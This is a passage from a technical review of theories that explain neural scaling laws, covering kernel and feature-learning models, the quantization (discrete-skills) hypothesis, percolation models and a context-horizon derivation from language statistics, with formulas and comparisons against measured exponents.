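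Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, added model size and training time. Their model uses only $N$ random mixtures of the full set of features. The parameter exponent equals the data exponent, but the exponent for training time is $(a-1)/b$. Under gradient descent, the error in pattern $k$ shrinks at a rate proportional to $\lambda_k$, so after $t$ steps the model has learned only roughly the first $t^{1/b}$ patterns. Because $b$ is greater than 1, this number grows more slowly than the number of steps. The best use of extra compute is therefore to increase training steps faster than parameters.

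This complicates the prediction that $\alpha_N = \alpha_D$. In the simplest case, which Bahri and colleagues also assume, the target draws equally on all features and $a = b$. A parameter exponent of 0.34 then corresponds to a time exponent of $0.34/1.34$, or about 0.25. The theory of discrete skills predicts the same two values for the parameter and data exponents. Because single-pass training ties data to training steps, a fitted "data exponent" may be a time exponent. Researchers can tell the two theories apart only by varying dataset size and the number of steps separately.

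### Where the power law comes from

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, asked what data must be like for a linear model to show a scaling law. Random data with equal variance in every direction did not produce one. In real data, by contrast, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which describes how the input values vary together, fell roughly as a power law. They found this in small colour images and in Wikipedia text converted to vectors with GPT-2's embedding table.

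Each of those images consists of 3,072 numbers, so the power law in their eigenvalues has to stop at 3,072 eigenvalues. Passing the images through a layer with random weights and a ReLU extended the power law, but a purely linear layer did not. On this account, non-linear layers let a model keep improving after it has more parameters than its input has numbers.

Their artificial data come from a hidden space with $M$ dimensions. While $N$ and $D$ are both smaller than $M$, and with the best regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the loss closely follows

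$$L - E \propto \left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{D}\right)^{\alpha} - \frac{1}{M^{\alpha}}$$

The two exponents are again equal, and the best strategy is to grow the model and dataset in proportion. Maloney and colleagues solve for the fully trained model directly, so their theory makes no prediction about training time, but it predicts that the power law ends when $N$ or $D$ approaches $M$. They found that $M$ has no effect on the intrinsic dimension, which depends only on $\alpha$. Data can therefore have a low intrinsic dimension and still contain very many patterns to learn.

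When Maloney and colleagues passed artificial data with 784 inputs through a wide ReLU layer, the loss stopped falling at about 784 examples. On MNIST images, which also have 784 inputs, the loss kept falling well beyond that point, so the artificial data lacked some property of real images.

This version of the theory is less vulnerable to the objection about tokens because it needs a list of eigenvalues but not a manifold. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) applies the approach to a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it.

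### Networks that learn their features

A fixed kernel leaves out much of what makes deep networks useful, because real networks change their features during training. Compute exponents from fixed-kernel theory had also come out smaller than those of real networks. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, addressed this with a solvable two-layer model that can strengthen the features it needs. If the time exponent with fixed features is $r$, and $r$ is less than 1, learning the features raises it to

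$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

For small $r$, the exponent nearly doubles. They call such tasks hard because the target has too much fine detail for the initial kernel, and they consider most real datasets hard in this sense. For easier tasks, the exponent does not change. Experiments with non-linear networks on artificial functions and images supported this distinction.

In the example above, feature learning would raise the time exponent from 0.25 to about 0.40, making it larger than the parameter exponent of 0.34 instead of smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues' value of 0.28 for single-pass training lies between the two predictions, so it doesn't clearly support either.

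The parameter exponent stays the same in this model, but that result depends on Bordelon and colleagues' restriction that training can only reweight the original $N$ features, not create new ones. Without this restriction, a model with a single feature could have fitted the entire target. Whether real networks can improve their parameter exponent by finding better features remains open.

In more recent models, learning is less gradual. In *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), each feature stays almost inactive and then switches on, at a time inversely proportional to its growth rate. Smaller initial weights lengthen the gaps between these events. If correlations in the data follow a power law, the sum of all the steps also follows one. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) analyses sharp transitions in how well an ideal learner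 recovers individual features, and *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) derives scaling laws for a hierarchy of features that the learner recovers one after another. These models keep the mathematics of the kernel theories but come close to describing learning as the acquisition of discrete skills. A sudden drop in the loss on one token would therefore be evidence against a fixed kernel, but not against these models.

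Liu and colleagues, in their work on one-third time scaling, also note that many solvable models minimise squared error, whereas language models use a softmax and cross-entropy. Sharma and Kaplan argue that the two losses scale alike, but their argument holds only when errors are small compared with the probabilities. Next-token predictions often put nearly all the probability on a few tokens, so the approximation is least reliable for the rest of the vocabulary, where the probabilities are small.

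### What would count against the view

The geometric theory's clearest prediction is that doubling a dataset's intrinsic dimension, while keeping the target generic, would halve both exponents. If the exponents did not change, the theory would be wrong for that data. A change of architecture should affect the exponents only if it also changes the measured dimension, so a steeper curve at the same dimension would also be evidence against the theory.

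This view predicts equal parameter and data exponents, but a difference between them would count against it only if researchers had trained every model to convergence, varied dataset size separately from the number of steps, and avoided the variance-limited plateaus. Even then, the difference might rule out the view only for models with fixed features. Maloney and colleagues suggest that a model that learns its features could have unequal exponents.

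A stricter test of the kernel version is to measure the spectrum and the target's coefficients, then use them to predict the exponent, as Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan did for MNIST. If such a prediction clearly failed on text, the result would be hard to reconcile with the kernel version.

The scaling laws that Barkeshli and colleagues found with random walks are some evidence against the theory, because they conflict with Maloney and colleagues' view that a power law in the loss has to come from one in the data. The geometric version has a possible reply, since a smooth kernel has a power-law spectrum even when the data are spread evenly over a surface. But a random walk moves between discrete points, so defenders of the theory would have to find a suitable manifold or spectrum inside the trained transformers.

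## The view that networks learn discrete skills in order of frequency

Some knowledge comes in separate pieces. A model that knows the capital of France, for example, is no closer to knowing the capital of Peru. The discrete-skills theory treats all learning this way. In this theory, a network has a long list of separate things to learn, and more parameters or data let it get further down the list.

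### Hutter's memorising learner

The simplest version is the learner that Hutter analysed, which memorises labelled items and errs only on new ones. If item $k$ arrives with probability $p_k$, the probability of an error after $D$ examples is

$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^D$$

The factor $(1-p_k)^D$ is the chance that none of those $D$ examples was item $k$.

Suppose that $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, which is roughly how word frequencies behave. The learner has probably seen the items with $p_k$ well above $1/D$ and probably hasn't seen those well below it. The boundary is at a rank of about $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. By the tail sum, the items beyond rank $n$ have a total probability proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so the error falls as

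$$D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

Depending on $\alpha$, the exponent can take any value between 0 and 1, including the small values that Hestness and colleagues measured. Models with a fixed number of parameters can't produce exponents that small. Hutter conjectures that any explanation of them needs data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something left to learn.

Single runs of this model are noisy. Hutter showed that the noise grows relative to the error as data accumulate, so a smooth curve requires averaging over many runs or over time. The learner also has unlimited memory, so the model has no parameter exponent.

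### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues replaced Hutter's items with skills and gave the network a limited capacity. They call each skill or piece of knowledge a quantum, after Max Planck's proposal that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. For example, a model that has to continue "2534 + 7261 =" needs to be able to add, because memorising every sum would be very inefficient. The theory makes three assumptions:

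1. Prediction depends on a list of quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not. Its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Scaling up therefore adds quanta from further down the same list.
3. Use frequencies follow a power law, so the $k$-th quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

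In the simplest version of Michaud and colleagues' model, each token depends on at most one quantum, and every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. A network with the first $n$ quanta then has a reducible loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The scaling law depends on how $n$ grows with parameters and data.

For parameters, they assume that every quantum takes up the same number, $m$. A network with $N$ parameters can hold about $N/m$ quanta, so

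$$L - E \propto \left(\frac{N}{m}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha_N = \alpha$$

For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum only if the training set has at least $\tau$ examples that use it. About $Dp_k$ of the $D$ examples use quantum $k$, so the last quantum that the network can learn is the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$. This gives

$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha_D = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha} = \frac{\alpha_N}{1+\alpha_N}$$

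This is Hutter's exponent, and Hutter's learner is the case where one example is enough. Requiring more examples makes the curve less noisy. The same exponent applies to training steps in a single pass through the data, if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used.

The data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent because each new quantum is rarer than the last and so needs more data to reach the threshold, but it needs no more parameters. With $\alpha = 0.34$, ten times the parameters give ten times as many quanta and lower the reducible loss to 46 per cent of its starting value. Ten times the data give only 5.6 times as many quanta and lower it to 56 per cent.

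These exponents assume that a missing quantum raises the loss by the same amount on every token that needs it, whichever quantum it is. A network that lacks a quantum might instead guess according to how common each token is overall, which would make its loss higher on rare tokens. Michaud and colleagues solved this case and found an extra factor that grows with $\log n$. Its effect on the exponent fades slowly as $n$ grows. For $\alpha = 0.34$, their formula gives a local exponent of only about 0.28 after a million quanta, so an exponent fitted to such a curve would understate $\alpha$.

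The model also treats parameters and data as separate limits on $n$, but in practice larger networks learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the separate derivations for parameters and data don't determine what happens when both are scarce. It proposes a joint law in which parameters and unique data together limit the number of quanta. Repeated passes over the same text don't help with the rarest quanta, because they add no new examples.

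### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues tested whether the mechanism works in real networks by building a dataset that satisfies the assumptions. Each input had 500 control bits, exactly one of which was on, and 100 random task bits. The control bit that was on selected one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to compute the parity of its own fixed set of three task bits (0 if the number of ones is even, 1 if it is odd). The $k$th most common subtask had a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, so $\alpha$ was 0.4.

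Parity suits the theory because a network that has found only two of the three relevant bits still can't predict the answer better than chance.

The experiments varied the width of a network with a single hidden layer from 10 to 500 units and, separately, the size of the dataset from 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each subtask, the loss plateaued and then dropped sharply, generally earlier for more common subtasks. The drops came at different scales, so the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps.

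The measured exponents did not always match the predictions. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues found that the time needed to learn a subtask was proportional to its frequency to the power −0.81, not −1, so the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. Using −0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction to 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap. The finite number of subtasks may explain some of the rest, since the loss falls faster than a power law once few subtasks remain to be learned.

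When they repeated the experiment with other values of $\alpha$, the parameter exponent was below $\alpha$ for small values and above it for large ones. The data exponent was well above the prediction when $\alpha$ was small. They suspect this happened because they stopped training when the average test loss was lowest, before the networks had learned every subtask they could. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number of subtasks learned grew roughly as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, as predicted.

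The experiment shows that discrete learning can produce a smooth scaling law, but it also makes the theory harder to test with exponents. If networks miss the predicted relation even on data designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, a language model's deviation from it is only weak evidence against discrete skills.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) analyses the same task mathematically. It represents each skill as a function uncorrelated with the others. It measures how strongly a model has learned a skill by the correlation between that function and the model's output. A skill can therefore be partly learned, which the original theory rules out.

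### Brill's percolation model

Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies at which skills are used follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) tries to explain why they would, using a model that also includes the smooth-function theory.

The model uses percolation theory, which describes the clusters that form when the sites or links of a grid are filled in at random. Brill places every possible input on a many-dimensional grid and links two neighbouring inputs if the same function gives the right answer for both. Linked inputs form a cluster. A language model might need one function to write a sonnet and another to choose a chess move, so the inputs for these two tasks would belong to different clusters. Brill treats the links as random because the format of the input has no particular relation to the structure of the task.

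The outcome depends on $p$, the share of neighbouring pairs that are linked. Above a critical value, $p_c$, one giant cluster dominates the data, and the network learns a single function on a connected manifold, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. At $p_c$, the data consist of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Each cluster acts as a quantum, and its size determines how often it is used. Below $p_c$, the sizes follow the same power law up to a cutoff, and Brill expects similar scaling.

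A second condition applies when there are many clusters, because the network still has to approximate the function on each one. If it devotes $n_k$ units of capacity to cluster $k$, the loss on that cluster falls as $n_k^{-c/d}$. Here $d$ is the cluster's intrinsic dimension, and $c$ is Sharma and Kaplan's 4 for linear pieces or 2 for constant ones. Brill's results for large models and datasets amount to

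$$\alpha_N = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{c}{d}\right), \qquad \alpha_D = \min\left(\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha},\ \frac{c}{d}\right)$$

with $N$ measured in units of capacity. When the functions are easy to approximate, $c/d$ is large and the exponents are those of the quantization model. When they are hard, $c/d$ is small and both exponents are those of the smooth-function theory, even though the data are in separate clusters. In between, the parameter exponent can follow one theory while the data exponent follows the other.

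In Brill's model, a network that allocates its capacity optimally improves on many clusters at once instead of finishing one before starting the next. This version of the theory therefore allows the loss on a single token to fall gradually, even if the token depends on only one quantum.

For grids with at least six dimensions, standard results give the clusters an intrinsic dimension of 4, and Brill derives $\alpha = 1$. A piecewise linear network then has $c/d = 1$, which puts it on the border between the two regimes for parameters and on the discrete side for data. The predicted data exponent is 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.28, and a later refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.37. Brill suggests that language models could still become more data-efficient, but the gap might also mean that the model is wrong for language. The predicted parameter exponent is 1 if capacity is proportional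 to the number of parameters and 0.387 if it is proportional to width. The value of 0.387 is close to the measured 0.34, but Brill offers it only as a conjecture.

The derivation of $\alpha = 1$ has a questionable step. Brill takes a cluster's rank, $k$, to be proportional to the share of data points in clusters of at least its size, $s$. This share falls as $s^{-1/2}$, which gives sizes proportional to $k^{-2}$. But a cluster's rank is the *number* of clusters at least as large, which falls as $s^{-3/2}$. Sizes then fall only as $k^{-2/3}$, which is too slow for the tail sum to converge, and most of the data are in small clusters. The formulas for the exponents still hold for any positive $\alpha$, but percolation would not give such a value.

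### Tests of the percolation model

Brill simulated datasets of 316 clusters and fitted them with a version of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a point's value from the closest training example. Over 50 simulations, the losses agreed well with the predicted curves. But Brill told the model which cluster each point belonged to and allocated capacity using the theory's formula. The simulation also grew each cluster from a starting point, which favours large clusters and so builds in the disputed ranking. The results therefore support the calculations more than they support the theory's account of neural networks.

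A later project that Brill mentored, *investigating neural scaling laws emerging from deep data*, used neural networks. It placed a single cluster in ordinary space and measured how the loss fell with more data. Nearest-neighbour regression gave an exponent of 0.49, against a prediction of 0.5. Neural networks gave exponents of about 0.7 and 0.5 in two sets of runs, against a prediction of 1. More irregular target functions produced the expected exponent only over ranges of at most a factor of ten. Imperfect training is a more likely cause of the low exponents than an overly simple target, which should make the loss fall faster than predicted. Because the project used only one cluster, it could not test whether networks learn clusters in order of size.

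In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) repeatedly split each cluster into smaller parts, forming a hierarchy. They assigned a hidden value to each part and made the target for a data point the scaled sum of the values of all the parts that contain it. With a linear formula, they could recover these hidden values more accurately from a trained network's activations than from the raw inputs. This suggests that networks represent the parts of a cluster, but the study did not measure scaling exponents.

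### Skills that depend on other skills

In multitask sparse parity, learning one subtask doesn't help with learning another. Real skills often build on each other, and a network may not learn a common skill until it has learned a rarer one that the common skill depends on. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, describes the independence of skills as one of the main limitations of the 2023 theory.

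It introduces compositional multitask sparse parity, in which several control bits can be on at once. If two are on, the network has to compute the parity of both sets of task bits together, so two three-bit problems become one six-bit problem. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits from 100 and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. A network that has already learned the two smaller parities can learn the larger one much more easily than a network starting from scratch. The order of learning would then depend on the links between skills as well as their frequencies.

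A parity of parities is still a parity, so a network could in principle learn it directly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) removes this shortcut by combining parities with NAND, an operation that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Moving a parity to a different level of the hierarchy then generally changes the answer. Training provides only the inputs and final answers, so the network has to learn the intermediate steps itself.

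*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) similarly objects that, for language models, the quantization hypothesis leaves the dependencies between skills largely unexplored. Dependencies need not change the exponents, because if most skills depend on more common ones, networks still learn them in nearly the same order of frequency. The predictions would fail if many common skills had rare prerequisites.

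### Skills that are common but hard

Frequency alone also predicts the wrong order if some skills are much harder than others. Even when a skill is needed very often in the training text, a large model may learn it and a small one may not, because the skill takes many parameters. A network with limited capacity should learn skills in order of how much each one reduces the loss per parameter.

If difficulty is unrelated to frequency and does not vary too wildly, this changes the coefficient but not the exponent. If rarer skills are also harder, the exponent changes. Suppose that the $k$-th skill takes a number of parameters proportional to $k^{\gamma}$. The first $n$ skills then need about $n^{1+\gamma}$ parameters, and

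$$\alpha_N = \frac{\alpha}{1+\gamma}$$

The data exponent stays at $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ if the number of examples needed per skill does not change. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.47$, the parameter exponent is 0.34 and the data exponent is 0.33. Discrete skills can therefore produce the nearly equal exponents that look like evidence for the smooth-function theory.

An architecture may also be unable to perform some tasks, however common they are. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds this possibility to the quantization model to explain why hybrid language models, which combine attention with recurrent layers, train more efficiently than standard transformers. It assumes that whether a model can express a task is independent of the task's frequency, and concludes that a more expressive model can reach a lower loss on the same budget.

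### What counts as a quantum

The original paper presents the hypothesis as informal conjectures, and its definition of a quantum doesn't specify how to decide where one ends and the next begins. Addition could be one quantum, or carrying a digit could be a quantum of its own. The choice affects the theory's predictions because use frequencies depend on how finely researchers divide skills into quanta. In Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson's data, every cluster splits into smaller clusters with the same statistical structure, so no level is the obvious one at which to count quanta.

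Without a definition, researchers have to identify quanta after training. Michaud and colleagues did this by grouping tokens for which a model's gradients were similar. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* objects that the resulting groups often don't correspond to skills people can interpret.

The lack of a definition also makes it hard to refute the claim that learning is all-or-nothing. If the loss on a token falls gradually, a defender can say that the token depends on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues say that universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and they accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Sharp drops in loss are ambiguous too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose that some training runs succeed at a task while others fail, and that apparent breakthroughs come from a continuous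 rise with scale in the share that succeed. Each run could still learn the skill completely or not at all, but the skill would not appear at a fixed model size.

Michaud's January 2026 essay falls back on a "weak quanta hypothesis", which keeps only the 2023 theory's claim that networks consist of discrete skills. That claim could be true even if difficulty and dependencies determine the order in which networks learn the skills, or if the skills' use frequencies don't follow a power law. But the scaling exponents follow only if all three of the theory's assumptions hold and each skill requires a fixed number of parameters and examples. The average loss curve therefore can't test discreteness alone, and the evidence has to come from individual skills or from inside the network.

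## The view that more data lets a model use longer context

Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart, in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, rank what a model learns by the distance between related tokens, whereas the theory of discrete skills ranks it by how often it is useful. A model can often predict the end of a common phrase from the last two or three words, but it may need a name from fifty tokens earlier to predict who opens the door at the end of a story. Relationships between distant tokens are weaker, so a model needs more text to detect them. In this theory, extra data lowers the loss mainly by extending the prediction horizon, which is how far back the model can make use of earlier text.

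### How the amount of data sets the horizon

Take two tokens that stand $n$ places apart. The strength of the link between token $a$ and token $b$ at this distance is the probability of finding them together, minus what that probability would be if they were independent:

$$C_{ab}(n) = P(X_i = a,\ X_{i+n} = b) - P(X_i = a)\,P(X_{i+n} = b)$$

For a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the table for each distance has about 67 million numbers. Cagnetta and colleagues summarise each table by its largest singular value, which measures the strength of the strongest pattern in it. They find that this value falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.

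A learner has only the counts from its $D$ training tokens, and these counts have a sampling error proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. A pattern at distance $n$ stands out from the noise once $n^{-\beta}$ exceeds a constant times $D^{-1/2}$. The horizon therefore grows as

$$n^*(D) \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

With $\beta = 0.88$, doubling the horizon takes 3.4 times as much text.

The value of a longer horizon depends on the conditional entropy $H_n$, the uncertainty that remains about the next token when an ideal predictor knows the previous $n$. The theory assumes that $H_n$ approaches its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$. That floor is the irreducible loss, $E$. A model that makes ideal use of everything within its horizon and ignores the rest has a loss of $H_{n^*}$, so

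$$L - E \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}, \qquad \alpha_D = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

With $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, ten times the data makes the horizon 3.7 times as long and cuts the reducible loss to 65 per cent of its starting value.

### Hilberg's hypothesis

The assumption about entropy is a form of Hilberg's hypothesis. In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it. Their uncertainty fell as they saw more of the text, and Shannon thought it was levelling off at about 100 letters. In 1990, Hilberg argued that the same data fitted an uncertainty that keeps falling in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of letters seen, so that the total entropy of a text would grow only as the square root of its length.

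Later versions allow the entropy per token to have a floor above zero. The total entropy of $t$ tokens is then the floor times $t$, plus a term that grows as $t^{1-\gamma}$. Hilberg's estimate corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$. Nobody knows the value of the floor, but researchers don't need it if they measure how much information two adjacent stretches of text share. *L²M* (2025) shows that the floor cancels out of this quantity, which still grows as a power of the length.

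### Measuring the two exponents

Researchers can estimate $\beta$ by counting pairs of tokens, but counting doesn't work for $\gamma$ because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with $n$. Cagnetta and colleagues used trained models instead. A model's average loss on tokens with exactly $n$ predecessors can't be lower than $H_n$, and it should get closer to $H_n$ as the training data grow. For small $n$, the losses converged to the same curve for GPT-2-style transformers, LLaMA-style transformers and Mamba, which is not a transformer. This suggests that the curve is a property of the text. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) reports the same convergence for contexts of up to 32 tokens, but it is not an independent check because the two studies share an author and models.

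They applied the method to TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Decay of entropy, $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured data exponent, first 8 points (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

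The WikiText values are less certain. The estimate of $\gamma$ uses only the first three context lengths, because the losses had not settled for longer ones. The correlations follow one power law at distances up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the estimate of $\beta$ uses six distances within the first range.

### Comparing the prediction with trained models

Cagnetta and colleagues measured the data exponent directly by training models on samples of different sizes. Most of the models were GPT-2-style, with about 98 million parameters. For WikiText they also used models with up to 600 million, and they checked at each dataset size whether a larger model would do better. They tuned the number of passes over the data, usually between 8 and 20, to get the lowest loss. Model size and training time therefore should not have limited the results, so this method measures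 the data exponent more cleanly than single-pass training can.

At each dataset size, they took the lowest loss among models with different maximum context lengths, then fitted a power law to the first five points, the first six, and so on. On WikiText, every fit agreed with the prediction, including the one that used all eight points. On TinyStories, they counted the fits as agreeing only up to 10 of the 12 points, because the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets. With all 12 points, its interval is 0.149 to 0.175, which barely overlaps the predicted range of 0.172 to 0.198. The theory predicts some flattening of this kind, because a model can't use a horizon longer than its context window.

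Neither the learning-curve fits nor the fits for $\gamma$ include a term for the irreducible loss. The comparison still makes sense because the theory links the slope of the total loss to the slope of the total conditional entropy in the same way. But the exponents can't be compared with Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28, which comes from a fit that includes the irreducible loss, $E$. If the irreducible loss were half of the total, a slope of 0.141 in the total loss would correspond to a true data exponent of 0.28.

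The missing constant also weakens the apparent evidence against fixed exponents. The measured intervals for the two datasets do not overlap, which is what one would expect if the exponent depended on the text. But if the datasets have different loss floors, omitting the constant could produce the same gap even when the true exponents are equal.

### Collapsing the learning curves

Measuring a single slope tests only the ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$. Values of 0.25 and 0.68, for example, would predict almost the same exponent as the measured values of 0.325 and 0.88. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore also tested $\gamma$ and $\beta$ separately, using the loss at each position in the context.

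Let $L_n(D)$ be the loss on tokens with exactly $n$ predecessors, for a model trained on $D$ tokens. The theory predicts that every such curve has the same shape:

$$L_n(D) = n^{-\gamma}\,\ell\!\left(\frac{D}{n^{2\beta}}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is one function for all $n$. The curve for 32 tokens of context should be the curve for 8 tokens, moved to 11.5 times as much data and scaled down to 64 per cent of the loss. If $\beta$ is wrong, the curves bend in different places. If $\gamma$ is wrong, they sit at different heights. And if extra data improved predictions at every distance at once, no pair of values would have to line the curves up. This makes the collapse a stricter test than the slope.

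On both datasets, the curves for GPT-2-style models fell close to a single line when rescaled with the measured exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues judged the match by eye. On TinyStories, it became visibly worse when $\beta$ moved outside its error range or $\gamma$ moved outside 0.31 to 0.34. On WikiText, the curves for more than 32 tokens had hardly begun to bend, so they provide little evidence of where the bend should be.

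The LLaMA-style model on TinyStories was an exception, because its curves lined up best with $\beta$ at about 0.65, well below the 0.88 measured from the text. Since $\beta$ describes the text, it should not depend on the architecture. A value of 0.65 would also imply a data exponent of 0.25, yet the model's overall learning curve was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

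### Fast learning within the horizon

The formula assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its horizon. If it does not, a second source of loss appears, because the model has enough data to detect a relationship but has not yet learned to exploit it fully. Suppose that this extra loss shrinks as $D^{-\delta}$ at any given distance. Adding it up over all distances within the horizon gives

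$$\alpha_D = \min\left(\delta,\ \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}\right)$$

The statistics of the text determine the exponent only if $\delta$ is the larger of the two.

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\delta$ for a GPT-2-style model on TinyStories. They tested context lengths of up to 12 tokens, using only datasets at least ten times larger than the model needed to start using each length. At every length, the loss approached its limit faster than $D^{-0.185}$. Each fit also had to estimate the limit, and setting it too high would make $\delta$ look larger than it is. The test also doesn't cover the longer distances that the model was just beginning to use, where slow learning would be hardest to distinguish from a short horizon.

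They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and models that count exact sequences of words. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length, so a method that can't reuse what it learned in one context for similar ones would need far too much data. Das and colleagues compared transformers of different depths with 32 tokens of context, and found that the shallower ones stopped improving sooner as the number of parameters increased. This is some related evidence, but the experiment varied model size, so it doesn't measure $\delta$.

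The horizon may not be a hard limit either. In artificial languages with a hierarchical grammar, convolutional networks can learn from less data than the theory seems to require, because they apply the same pattern detectors at every position. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that some undiscovered architecture might also learn natural language from less data and have a larger data exponent.

### Longer contexts and larger datasets

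The experiments reached horizons of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. WikiText contains about 130 million tokens, while Llama 3's training set had 15 trillion. If $\beta$ stayed at 0.94, that much more data would stretch a horizon of 30 tokens to about 15,000. The formula would hold at that scale only if both power laws continued over distances hundreds of times longer than those tested, and the slope of the correlations in WikiText already changes at 32 tokens.

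The evidence that distant text keeps helping prediction is good. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that conditional entropy often kept falling as context grew to at least 10,000 characters. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, used Qwen and Llama models to estimate how much information adjacent stretches of long documents share. This shared information grew as a power law over three orders of magnitude, with exponents that imply a $\gamma$ of 0.34 to 0.40 for books and 0.37 to 0.44 for scientific documents.

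Other measurements give lower values of $\gamma$. In the horizon theory, the benefit of one more token at distance $n$ falls as $n^{-(1+\gamma)}$. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, compared intact context with the same words scrambled to measure the part of this benefit that comes from word order. Over ten collections of texts and distances of up to about 1,000 tokens, this part fell with an average exponent of 1.18, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 0.18. With $\beta$ at 0.9, values of $\gamma$ from 0.18 to 0.44 would give data exponents from 0.10 to 0.24, so predicting the data exponent for another dataset requires measuring both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on that dataset.

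The power law is also in dispute. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) reports that entropy growth in natural language is compatible with a power of the *logarithm* of length. The result is for higher-order entropies, which weight frequent sequences more heavily than the ordinary entropy in the loss does, so it conflicts with Hilberg's hypothesis only indirectly.

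Some evidence at a larger scale supports the predicted order of learning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. For each token in a test set, they measured how much context the model needed to reach 90 per cent of its full predictive performance. On average, the model learned tokens later if they needed more context, and this trend continued beyond 256 tokens of context. But the model also learned rare tokens later, and patterns that span a long context tend to be rare, so the theory of discrete skills could explain the same trend.

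Liu and Gore accept that the predicted exponents match early training but argue that a steeper law, with an exponent near one third, applies later. The horizon theory does not predict the parameter exponent.

### Dębowski's derivation from word frequencies

Dębowski's *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* also derives scaling from the statistics of language, but it starts from Zipf's law, the power law in word frequencies. If the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $k^{-1/v}$, with $v$ between 0 and 1, the number of different words in a text of $t$ tokens grows as $t^v$, which is Heaps' law. New words therefore keep appearing, but at a rate that falls as $t^{-(1-v)}$.

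The next step assumes that each new item brings some information that nothing earlier in the text could have predicted. The entropy then has a part that grows at least as fast as $t^v$, as in Hilberg's hypothesis. A model trained on $D$ tokens can't do better than an ideal predictor that has all $D$ of them as context, and a model with $N$ parameters can store only an amount of information proportional to $N$. These two constraints give

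$$\alpha_D \le 1 - v, \qquad \alpha_N \le \frac{1-v}{v}$$

These are upper limits on the exponents because the argument only gives a lower bound on the loss. When the exponents equal these limits, they match those of the quantization model.

Estimates from text compression put $v$ at about 0.8, which gives upper limits on the scaling exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found higher exponents, 0.28 for data and 0.34 for parameters. Either one of the assumptions fails for language models or $v$ is lower than the compression estimates. Lufkin and colleagues' measurements correspond to a $v$ of 0.56 to 0.66, which would remove the conflict if the same growth continued from single documents to whole training sets.

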